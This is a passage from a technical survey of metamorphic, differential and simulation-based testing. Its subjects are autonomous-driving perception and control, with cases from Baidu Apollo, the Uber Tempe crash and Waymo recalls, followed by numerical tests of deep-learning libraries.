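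This relation has a firmer basis than the weather relations for steering, because it follows from Baidu's description of the filter. If the filter discards the added points, the network receives the same input, so the two lists should be identical. This is a stricter requirement than the one Zhou and Sun chose.

They took their frames from a recording Baidu's engineers made one morning in September 2017. They drew 1,000 frames at random for each of three settings, scattering 10, 100 or 1,000 points outside the region of interest, and ran Apollo on each frame with and without the added points. To keep the check simple, they compared only the number of obstacles and counted a violation when Apollo detected fewer with the added points.

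| Points added | Violations in 1,000 pairs | Rate if each point acted independently |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) | 24% |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) | 94% |

The last column shows the violation rate expected if each added point has the same chance p of removing an obstacle, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n points. The first row gives p ≈ 0.27 per cent. The measured rate rises much more slowly than the expected rate, which suggests that the frames differ. Some probably contain an obstacle that the network only just detects and loses after a slight disturbance, while in others it loses no obstacle even when 1,000 points are added.

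In one pair of frames, ten points made a pedestrian disappear. In another, 1,000 points removed three cars.

### What a shorter list means

Comparing obstacle counts misses some violations. If Apollo no longer detects a pedestrian but reports a new obstacle where there is none, the count stays the same and the pair passes. The true violation rate of O ⊆ O′ may therefore be higher than the table shows.

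However, Apollo can report fewer obstacles without having missed a real one. The network may have split one lorry into two obstacles in the first run and reported it as one in the second. Or the missing obstacle may have been a false detection, such as a patch of road classified as a car. Either result would break the relation, because points outside the region should have no effect, but neither would put anyone in danger. Zhou and Sun did not compare the lists with what was on the road, so the share of violations that involved real obstacles is unknown.

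They also describe no control run in which Apollo processed the same frame twice without added points. Random variation between runs on a graphics processor would affect all three settings equally, so it can hardly account for more than the 2.7 per cent at ten points and cannot explain the main finding. But it could account for much of that 2.7 per cent, which is the most striking of the three figures.

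The experiment also does not show which step was at fault. According to Baidu's description, the network should never have received the added points. Either the filter let some of them through or the network used data that the filter had not processed. Testers could find out which by checking whether the filter's output is the same for both frames, as it should be.

Random points also differ from real sensor noise. A laser beam that hits an insect doesn't reach the wall behind it, so a real particle usually replaces one point with another. Zhou and Sun added points without removing any, and some may have been where no beam could reach, such as behind a building. This difference has little bearing on whether Apollo meets its specification, because the filter should discard such points wherever they come from, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often a car in traffic would lose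 an obstacle. The later tool *LiRTest* uses geometric and weather changes meant to reflect real conditions.

Zhou and Sun overstate their result when they write that ten random points could make the car fail to detect an obstacle with a probability of 2.7 per cent. At a million points a second and 100,000 points a frame, the scanner produces about ten frames a second, so an obstacle missing from one frame is missing for about a tenth of a second. The tracker, which they did not test, may bridge such a gap, and the car's radar and cameras may detect the obstacle independently. Adding noise to a whole sequence of frames and measuring how long each obstacle stayed missing would have revealed more about the car.

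The weakness may extend beyond LiDAR. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness of parts of a scene and found that Apollo's camera module detected obstacles inconsistently (*Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*).

### Baidu's reply and the crash in Tempe

Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Baidu's team answered the bug report about 24 hours after the crash. The team wrote, "It might happen", and suggested training the network further with altered data.

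Zhou and Sun treat this as confirmation of the error. The reply includes an admission that obstacles can disappear, but no explanation of the cause. The suggested remedy would suit a weakness the network had learned, but fixing a filter that lets through points it should discard requires correcting its code.

They also note the timing and that Uber's car carried the same type of Velodyne scanner. They acknowledge that they had no access to Uber's software, but they present the crash as evidence that conventional testing is inadequate and that metamorphic testing can help. Whether their test is relevant to the crash depends on how Uber's system failed. The fullest account is the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

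Uber's system detected Herzberg with radar 5.6 seconds before impact and with LiDAR 5.2 seconds before. It tracked her until the car hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
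| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the road like other traffic, although she was walking steadily across it. The NTSB also says the system was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

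The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. The system also limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. At the car's speed of about 72 km/h, stopping within these limits takes about 42 metres, so the car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid a collision within the limits, and the design did not allow full braking just to reduce the force of a crash. The car struck her at about 63 km/h.

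The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Relations for the faults in Tempe

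Outsiders can't test the software of Uber or the robotaxi company Waymo, so they can only judge from the records which relations would have exposed the software's failures.

Zhou and Sun's relation would not have exposed the fault in Tempe. It detects when obstacles disappear from a single frame, but Herzberg remained on the list of obstacles throughout, and changing her classification from "vehicle" to "bicycle" leaves the number of obstacles the same. The failure also developed over several seconds, in parts of the software that correspond to the steps Zhou and Sun left out.

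An invariance relation for path prediction would have been better suited. The tester records the positions of a person crossing a road and runs the prediction software on them twice, once with the label "pedestrian" throughout and once with labels that switch as they did in Tempe. The person moves the same way in both runs, so both predictions should lead into the car's lane. Uber's software would very probably have violated this relation, because it discarded the earlier positions each time the label switched.

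RMT's traffic-rule relation, under which the car must slow down when the tester adds a pedestrian, could also have worked, but only with a moving scene in which someone crosses outside a crosswalk. The published version pastes pedestrians at the edge of the road in still pictures, which contain no earlier positions for the software to discard.

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay and switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Safety reviewers could have questioned both choices without running any tests. Differential testing would also have shown the consequences. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but they still differ sharply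 from what Uber's system did in the same situation.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses but sometimes drove on too early. The company describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The recall was a software update covering 3,067 vehicles.

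The fault arose from a conflict between the software's rule to wait for school buses and its rule to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's software predicted the intentions of other road users. It began to classify a waiting Waymo as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the way.

The car would probably have passed a test based on the kind of relation that RMT and AutoMT use. Such a test would require the car to slow down when the tester adds a school bus with flashing lights, and the car did slow down. The violation came seconds later, so the test has to follow the car until the bus turns off its lights.

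Such a test hardly needs a metamorphic relation, because the law requires the car to stay where it is while the lights flash, and a program can check this on a single run. The obstacle was finding a scene that triggered the fault, not the oracle problem. Relations can help find such scenes by generating variations. For instance, the tester could keep the lights flashing for another 30 seconds or put a second bus behind the waiting car. The direction of approach also matters, since in the incident that led NHTSA to open its investigation, the car came out of a side street and passed in front of the bus.

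Replaying ordinary trips at random would seldom reproduce the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with it over about seven weeks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the company was making more than half a million trips a week by the following spring. Differential testing, running the old and new versions on the same simulated school-bus encounters, would have been more efficient. Because the behaviour appeared only with the August release, the new version should have set off while the old one waited.

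The incidents continued after the software update. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported that every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry is meant to determine, among other things, whether the later incidents had the same cause.

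### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

An invariance relation for rain would be the wrong test, because deep water changes the correct response. A directional relation ("add standing water, and the car should slow down") has the right form, but the car would have passed it. Perception seems to have worked, and the car slowed down, but not enough.

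A tester could vary the depth of the water and require that the car never go faster in deeper water. If v(w) is the car's speed at depth w, the relation is v(w₂) ≤ v(w₁) whenever w₂ > w₁. But a car that slows from 60 to 40 and then to 30 km/h as the water rises passes this test even though it drives into the flood. The test also needs a known answer, which is that v(w) must be zero at any depth the car can't cross. Engineers who know the vehicle have to supply the greatest depth it can cross.

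Waymo first kept its cars away from places and weather where they were more likely to encounter flooded high-speed roads. This reduces the danger but does not correct how the software reacts to water. The company was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

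Existing relations could have revealed part of the recognition problem. If the software recognises a row of cones in daylight but not after the tester darkens the scene or adds a lorry, it violates an invariance relation. If it misses the cones in both versions, the outputs match and the test passes. The tester then needs a directional relation, in which adding cones and a closure sign to an open lane must make the car leave or avoid that lane. AutoMT could not express this rule, because its fixed list of responses has no entry for staying out of a lane.

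Like the school-bus fault, the priority problem calls for a relation that combines two demands on the car. Suppose the car correctly keeps out of a lane closed by cones when the road is otherwise empty. The tester then adds a slow lorry ahead in the open lane. The car should brake behind the lorry and still keep out of the closed lane. The car would pass a test with only the cones or only the lorry, because the fault would appear only when both were present.

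This relation also has a limit, because swerving between the cones may be the best available choice if a person suddenly steps into the open lane. To avoid false alarms, the tester should add only obstacles that the car has enough room to brake for, given its speed and distance from them.

Waymo updated its software in June to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a remedy. Test scenes made only from the spring incidents may have been too narrow to test the June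 update, for the same reason that a network retrained on artificial fog can pass a test that uses the same fog.

### A hidden police officer

The second of the two November recalls concerns intersections where police officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentions a Waymo that followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after the officer was temporarily hidden from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that on 8 May 2026 the car stopped when the officer signalled, cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it drove into the intersection and hit another vehicle.

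Of these failures, this one fits an invariance relation best. In the source scene, an officer signals the car to stop and remains visible. In the follow-up scene, a passing lorry hides the officer from the car for two seconds. The officer's instruction still applies, so the car must stay where it is in both scenes.

MetaOD, which pastes objects into photographs, is similar to this test, but it works on single pictures, where reporting a fault because the detector missed a hidden officer would be a false alarm. Such a test therefore has to leave out the case that led to the collision. To include it, the tester must use sequences of pictures and check what the car does, since the detector's output is allowed to change.

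### Sun glare, fog and dust

An investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is the closest match to the weather relations in DeepTest and DeepRoad. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, a Romanian news report, describes nine crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. The regulator has not established a defect or decided on a recall.

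Adding fog or glare to recorded scenes could reveal whether the system stops reacting to a car or pedestrian ahead. Testers know how to imitate the conditions in which the nine crashes happened, so such metamorphic relations are more likely to expose a fault here than in the Waymo cases. They would have to cover braking as well as steering, since a car can stay in its lane and still hit a stationary vehicle.

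A directional relation would suit poor visibility better than an invariance relation, because careful drivers slow down when they can see less. It would require the system to slow down and warn the driver as visibility worsens, early enough for the driver to take over. The regulator is also examining the warning, which Tesla changed from red to yellow and made silent. Finding out whether drivers notice the new warning in time requires experiments with people, because comparing two software outputs cannot measure this.

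## Tests in simulated driving and during operation

Several of the failures on public roads developed over seconds, but DeepTest, DeepRoad and RMT check one picture at a time. In such offline tests, the driving model runs on recorded or edited frames, and its steering does not affect later frames. In closed-loop tests, the model steers a simulated or real vehicle, so an error on one frame changes what the camera records next.

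### Errors that fade and errors that add up

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the model returns a new steering angle ten times a second. On one frame, the model turns the front wheels 5° too far. This would violate a weather relation with a tolerance of 4°. But in a tenth of a second the car turns by less than 2°, and it would take another second to drift 30 centimetres off course. If the model steers correctly on the next few frames, it brings the car back well before then.

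Now suppose the error is only 0.5° but occurs on every frame. Each output passes a tolerance of 1°. If nothing corrects the error, the car's distance from its proper course after t seconds is roughly

y = v²δt² / (2L),

where δ is the error in radians. After three seconds the car is about 1.5 metres off course, enough to take it out of most lanes.

A working model steers back towards the centre of the lane when the car drifts. If it turns the wheels back by k degrees for every metre the car is off centre, a constant steering error of b degrees leaves the car b/k metres from the centre. With b = 0.5, the car settles half a metre off centre if k is 1, and two metres off if k is 0.25. k is hard to estimate from ordinary recordings, because the human driver kept the car near the middle of the lane in almost every frame.

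### What offline tests miss

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and online testing on three Udacity models, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. The experiments used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, with 32 settings such as road type, speed and weather. They covered more than 700 scenarios and took about 350 hours of simulation.

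They first checked whether simulated pictures could replace real ones. Of 100 random scenarios, 92 resembled some stretch of the real Udacity test recording, with steering angles that differed by at most 2.5° on average. They called a model's results consistent if its average errors on the simulated and real frames were within 2.5° of each other. Autumn and Komanda met this standard for about 96 per cent of the pairs, and Chauffeur for 66 per cent. The standard is lenient because the models' average errors on the whole real recording were only about 0.9° to 1.4°, so a model's error could nearly triple in the simulator and its results would still count as consistent. In every inconsistent pair, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated frames, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs.

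The main comparison measured the model offline by its average steering error over a scenario, and in closed loop by the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. A distance of 1.5 metres or more counted as a safety violation. Neither measure is a metamorphic test, since the simulator supplies the correct angle, but a metamorphic test on single frames, like the offline measure, can miss violations that appear only when the model steers the car.

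Large offline errors always led to serious lane departures in the simulator, but many departures also occurred in scenarios with small offline errors, because the errors accumulated. Offline tests are therefore more reliable for rejecting a model than for accepting one. The harmless 5° error described above is consistent with this, because Ul Haq and colleagues averaged errors over whole scenarios.

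They also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which offline tests would be enough. No condition predicted agreement between the two kinds of test with a probability above 71 per cent, so developers can't use offline results to decide which simulations to skip. Real cars are hardly an alternative to simulation, since *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the study, calls closed-loop tests on public roads expensive and very dangerous.

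### Chained relations about another car

Offline tests can still yield more information if testers compare several altered versions of a picture with each other. Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022) call this sequential metamorphic testing in *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems*. For example, testers can paste a car into a picture at nine positions from left to right. The pictures do not follow one another in time, and the model's steering never moves a vehicle.

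Their opening example shows the idea but not its advantage. Autumn returned a steering angle of 0.02 for an empty road, 0.02 after they added a red car and −0.09 after they added a blue one. Positive angles mean left, and 1 is the largest angle. With a tolerance of 0.12, both additions pass. Comparing the outputs for the two cars shows that the change of colour turned a slight left into a slight right. But the outputs for the blue car and the empty road also differ by 0.11, so a stricter tolerance would have caught the problem without chaining.

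Chaining helps more when the tester doesn't know how the steering should respond to a car ahead. A small swerve may be reasonable, so the steering on an empty road is a poor basis for comparison, but the car's colour should make no difference.

Luu and colleagues tested Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn on 5,615 Udacity frames. The table gives the share of violations when the steering angle had to differ by more than 2° (taking the maximum as 25°, as Tian and colleagues do).

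| Change to the picture | What counts as a violation | Chauffeur | Rambo | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a car ahead to one side | Steering further towards that side | 8.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Move an oncoming car to one side | Steering further towards that side | 13.2% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Change a red car to blue or grey | Different steering | 18.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Add snow to a scene with a car | Different steering | 35.8% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

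These figures understate the violation rate because Luu and colleagues counted violations only on straight roads, which make up 75.9 per cent of the frames, but divided by all frames. On straight roads alone, changing the car from red to blue altered Chauffeur's steering by more than 2° in 35 per cent of frames, compared with the published 26.6 per cent.

The results also reported with no tolerance add little. Every straight-road frame violates Chauffeur's colour relation, because two computed angles are almost never identical. The violation rates for the position relations on straight roads were between 47 and 63 per cent, and a model that reacted at random would violate them about 50 per cent of the time.

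Rambo and Autumn did worst when the other car was 200 pixels to the left, near the line between the lanes. With an oncoming car there, Autumn steered further left than with the same car in the centre of the picture in 21.9 per cent of all frames. Some of these violations may be harmless. A model that swerves 3° to the right to avoid a car straight ahead, but drives straight on when the car is safely to the left, violates the relation because it has steered 3° further left. Checking whether the model also steers left of its course on the empty road would distinguish such violations from steering towards the oncoming car.

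Autumn's steering changed by more than 10° on 11,635 frames with DeepRoad's generated snow, but here even a 2° change in snow was rare. This difference makes it more likely that something in DeepRoad's images caused the extreme deviations, although the two snow effects may hide different amounts of the road.

In November 2025, Liu, Luu and colleagues applied 75 further relations to the same three models in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*. Chauffeur's average violation rate fell from 37.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent as they raised the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.2. The strongest darkening produced some of the highest rates, with violations in 45 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They describe this condition as completely dark, and a black picture has no correct steering angle. More usefully, they recount a later study in which chained relations exposed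 dangerous failures by Autoware, a complete driving system, to keep a safe distance.

### Repainting the simulator's view

DeepRoad and AutoMT also use generated scenes, but the tested model never steers a car through them. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* describes a way to do this. The researchers tried three kinds of edit:

- Instruction editing changes the whole picture according to a command such as "change season to autumn".
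- Inpainting keeps the road, which the simulator can mark exactly, and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then reworks the whole picture, guided by the edges in the original.

Diffusion models take seconds per image, and because they process each frame separately, the scenery could change completely from one frame to the next. The researchers therefore used them only to make training examples for CycleGAN, a faster image-translation network. For each condition and kind of edit, they made 2,000 pairs of original and edited frames and trained a CycleGAN to imitate the edit. The trained networks added only 2 per cent to the simulation time.

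During a test, the simulator draws a frame, the CycleGAN repaints it, and the driving model outputs a steering angle from the repainted frame. The simulator then moves the car along the original track, so the tester can check directly whether the car left its lane, without choosing a tolerance for the angle.

The automatic road checker described earlier rejects an edit if the similarity of the two road areas is below 0.9. The researchers set this limit by comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left bends and right bends. Survey participants thought the road had changed in three of the 51 edits the checker approved. If the CycleGAN's pictures had the same error rate, about 118 of the 2,000 frames in a run would show the wrong road. These frames would hardly matter if they were scattered through the run, but several in a row on the same bend could make a good model drive off the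 track and produce a false alarm.

The tests covered four lane-keeping models in nine conditions with each of the three kinds of edit, for a total of 108 runs. These runs produced 600 failures (collisions and lane departures), 20 times as many as the simulator's own weather and lighting produced. Even in familiar conditions such as summer, a model based on a vision transformer left its lane 22 times and had five collisions. In the least familiar conditions, the Epoch model failed in up to 87.5 per cent of the track's sectors, so its failures were not limited to a single difficult bend.

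The total depends heavily on the kind of edit. For DAVE-2, instruction editing produced 107 failures and plain inpainting only 12. People had rated instruction editing the least realistic, so the 600 failures are a poor estimate of how the models would perform with real autumn leaves or dust. The inpainting result is more trustworthy because inpainting leaves the road untouched, although the CycleGAN may alter the road when it reproduces the edit.

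The researchers also used the method to test the driving system InterFuser in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They found 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had missed.

### Predicting crashes from edited frames

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a system and its surroundings. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) use the term for a simulated car whose camera frames they edit with Stable Diffusion. Their three relations require the output of the driving model DAVE-2 to stay about the same when they slightly change the background, add snow or narrow the lane. They treat a violation as a warning that the car is about to crash.

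They scored the relations on recorded crashes in the Udacity simulator because Stable Diffusion is too slow to run while the car drives. The table compares the relations with DeepRoad and with SelfOracle, which measures how unfamiliar an image is. Precision is the share of warnings that preceded a crash.

| Method | Crashes predicted (of 196) | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add snow | 141 (72%) | 15.0% | 66% |
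| Change the background | 137 (70%) | 16.0% | 64% |
| Narrow the lane | 135 (69%) | 18.1% | 61% |
| SelfOracle with a VAE | 107 (55%) | 5.8% | 37% |
| DeepRoad | 44 (22%) | 6.4% | 15% |

The new relations predicted more crashes but also raised false alarms more than twice as often. Their precision was higher only because Zhang and colleagues scored them on 480 harmless cases and SelfOracle's VAE on 3,142. With 3,142 harmless cases, the snow relation's false alarm rate of 15 per cent would give about 471 false alarms and a precision of 23 per cent (141/612), which is lower than SelfOracle's. A fair comparison would test every method on the same cases and set each threshold to give the same false alarm rate.

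Of the three relations, narrowing the lane predicted the fewest crashes but tended to give the earliest warnings, many more than five seconds before the crash. For a monitor in a moving car, earlier warnings could be more useful than a few additional detections.

### Metamorphic checks while the car drives

Murphy proposed in 2008 to run metamorphic checks on ordinary software during operation. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, apply the idea to steering networks. Their monitor, MarMot, alters each camera frame, runs the network again on the altered frame without using the output to steer, and measures how far that output is from what the metamorphic relation requires.

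Four invariance relations darken the picture, add noise, blur it or change its colours. The colour change is called "Increase Contrast", but it sets the colour saturation of every pixel to the same value. The fifth relation mirrors the picture, which should give the opposite steering angle.

To avoid alarms over single frames, MarMot combines the deviations u from the previous ten:

score at time t = u(t−1) + u(t−2)/2 + … + u(t−10)/10.

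A deviation of 5° on one frame adds at most 5 to the score, whereas a lasting deviation of 2° brings it to about 5.9. With an alarm threshold of 5.5, only the lasting deviation would therefore trigger an alarm. In the experiments, the threshold was 10 per cent above the highest score during normal driving.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on the LeoRover, a small four-wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape, and on DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. On the rover, they applied 13 image filters, such as noise and fog, and made physical changes, such as covering a line or shining a torch. They also trained faulty networks with DeepCrime's methods, using wrong labels, noisy images or a bad learning rate. The simulated car drove in rain, fog, snow and changing daylight, or with faulty networks.

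The other monitors were SelfOracle, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 16 times with random neurons switched off, and the ensemble uses differences between its networks' outputs as a sign of uncertainty. The table shows how many departures from the track each monitor detected beforehand. Ranges give the results for the rover's two tracks, and SelfOracle's figures are for its best version on each vehicle.

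| Vehicle and problem | Mirror relation | Best other relation | SelfOracle | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, image filters | 35–65% | 15–33% | 17–27% | 31–37% | 0% |
| Rover, physical changes | 44–56% | 33% | 11–18% | 11% | 0% |
| Rover, faulty network | 100% | 83% | 9–12% | 33–53% | 33–50% |
| Simulated car, weather and daylight | 54% | 34% | 100% | 26% | 17% |
| Simulated car, faulty network | 43% | 88% | 79% | 22% | 46% |

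On the rover, MarMot's advantage over SelfOracle was clearest when the network was faulty. SelfOracle examines only the camera image, which looks normal until the rover begins to leave the track. MarMot uses the network's output, so it can detect the problem earlier. It also had more time to do so, because the faulty networks drove for an average of 20 to 40 seconds before leaving the track, compared with five to seven seconds after an image filter or physical change.

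The best relation differed between the vehicles. Mirroring caught every faulty network on the rover, but in the simulator it caught fewer than half of the departures that faulty networks caused, and the colour change did best. A developer would have to find out which relation works on their vehicle before relying on it. The results for physical changes are imprecise because there were only nine recordings per track.

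This sensitivity also causes false alarms. In normal driving, the mirror relation raised three false alarms on the rover's second track and none on the first. Ayerdi and colleagues then recorded laps that the rover completed safely despite milder problems. On one track, the mirror relation raised an alarm in 50 per cent of the laps with image filters and 53 per cent of those with faulty networks. An engineer might welcome the alarms about faulty networks, but a car that stopped at every alarm would be hard to use.

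They measured the computing cost on the moving rover but scored the alarms on recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether an alarm would have kept the rover on the track. If the rover needed two seconds to react, the checks would be much worse at detecting image filters and physical changes, but barely worse at detecting faulty networks. The checks were fast enough for ten frames a second, except for the noise relation, whose implementation was slow.

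### When the simulated world is wrong

A violation in simulation can come from the driving software, the simulator or the way the tester changed the scene. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland ran into the last of these problems while testing a drone's control software. They rotated and shifted simulated scenes and expected the drone to behave the same way relative to its surroundings, but it had trouble landing in some orientations. The researchers had rotated every object except the sun, so a shadow fell on the landing pad.

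The relation did not strictly apply, because the lighting had changed along with the orientation. But real landing pads have shadows too, so the accident revealed a weakness in the drone's vision. The researchers switched to a sensor that was less sensitive to light. The same series of tests also found an ordinary bug, in which certain numerical values made the obstacle-avoidance software malfunction and the drone crash.

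Driving simulators have bugs of their own. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2024) developed metamorphic tests for them, and Liu and colleagues describe how they refine the scenarios and relations as they find problems. To locate a fault, testers can replace the neural network with a simple scripted driver that ignores the camera. If rotating the whole scene, including the sun, still changes the scripted car's path, the network can't be the cause.

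Unlike offline testing, simulation shows what happens after an error. The tester can see whether a 5° deviation fades within a second or sends the car off the road, and can repeat the drive with one thing changed. Whether the same would happen on a real road depends on how realistic the simulated images, physics and timing are.

The images used in testing affect monitors as well as driving models. The version of SelfOracle that detected every departure in simulated bad weather detected only about 10 per cent of the departures that image filters or physical changes caused on the real rover. However, the rover's problems also differed in kind and began more abruptly. Repainting a scene changes only the image, so a road that looks icy has the same grip as a dry one. The simulator pauses while the CycleGAN repaints a frame, so repainting causes no delay. A real car keeps moving while its driving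 model computes a response, and at 72 km/h it travels two metres in a tenth of a second. If a simulation doesn't reproduce this response time, a model that steers well in it may still react too late on the road.

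## Relation-based tests of machine-learning libraries

A driving model with well-trained weights can still steer wrongly if the library that runs it miscalculates. Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow do the arithmetic for most neural networks, and errors can arise at several levels:

- An operator is a basic function such as matrix multiplication. Its code may return a wrong result for unusual inputs.
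- A graph optimiser rearranges a network's operators to save time, for example by merging two into one, and may change what they compute.
- A compiler translates the network into code for a particular processor and may translate it incorrectly.
- A kernel is the routine that carries out an operator on that processor. It may, for example, calculate with too few digits.

Some of these faults crash the program. Others are silent, meaning that the program returns a wrong result without an error message. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had given high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. In 57 of them (19 per cent), PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, had silently changed a model's output. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from training properly. Unlike a mistake in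 a user's own training code, a library bug can affect every model that uses the faulty function.

### An identity in 32-bit arithmetic

Many operators have exact algebraic properties that can serve as metamorphic relations. Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, is an example:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Adding a constant c to every score leaves softmax unchanged, so softmax(x + c) = softmax(x), because the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by exp(c), which cancels.

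A program that follows the formula literally can violate this relation. For the scores 0 and 0.1, it returns the probabilities 0.475 and 0.525. If the tester adds 100 to both scores, the exponentials exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and become infinite. The program then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number") for both probabilities. The violation reveals a real fault, which programmers avoid by subtracting the largest score from every score before computing the exponentials.

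Even a program with this correction can violate the relation, because a 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the computer stores 1,000,000.1 as 1,000,000.125.

| Constant added | Difference between the stored scores | Second probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.524979 |
| 1,000 | 0.099976 | 0.524973 |
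| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 0.531209 |
| 100,000,000 | 0 | 0.5 |

Softmax is correct in every row for the scores it receives. The error comes from the addition that creates the follow-up input. The tester can avoid this error by starting with the scores 0 and 0.125, which stay exact when 1,000,000 is added. After subtracting the largest score, the program works with −0.125 and 0 in both runs, so the outputs should be identical and the check needs no tolerance.

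This rounding problem is the counterpart of label preservation, but it is easier to handle because the tester can calculate exactly how far the stored scores are from the intended ones, rather than having to judge whether a foggy picture still shows a truck.

Testers can also choose a relation that is mathematically false. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, use language models to turn reports of old bugs into tests for similar functions. In one old bug, PyTorch's compiled multiplication gave different results for a × b and b × a. A language model wrote the same check for fmod, which returns the remainder of a division. But the remainder of 7 divided by 3 is 1, and that of 3 divided by 7 is 3, so a correct program fails the check. Their tool, TransFuzz, rejected this test at a later stage, in which a language model assesses whether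 the check could fail without a bug. One counterexample is enough to show that such a relation is false, so no survey of human judges is needed.

### What the tolerance hides

Most library tests need a tolerance because optimisers and graphics processors change the order of calculations. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first.

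When a computer adds up n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 products, this limit is about 0.006 per cent of that sum, but the actual error is usually much smaller because rounding errors partly cancel. A test with a tolerance based on this worst case therefore misses many real mistakes.

Researchers often use one fixed tolerance. In *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared matching functions in seven libraries and allowed outputs to differ by up to 0.001. They found 68 output inconsistencies. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave the same number, while 0.01 would have missed eight of them.

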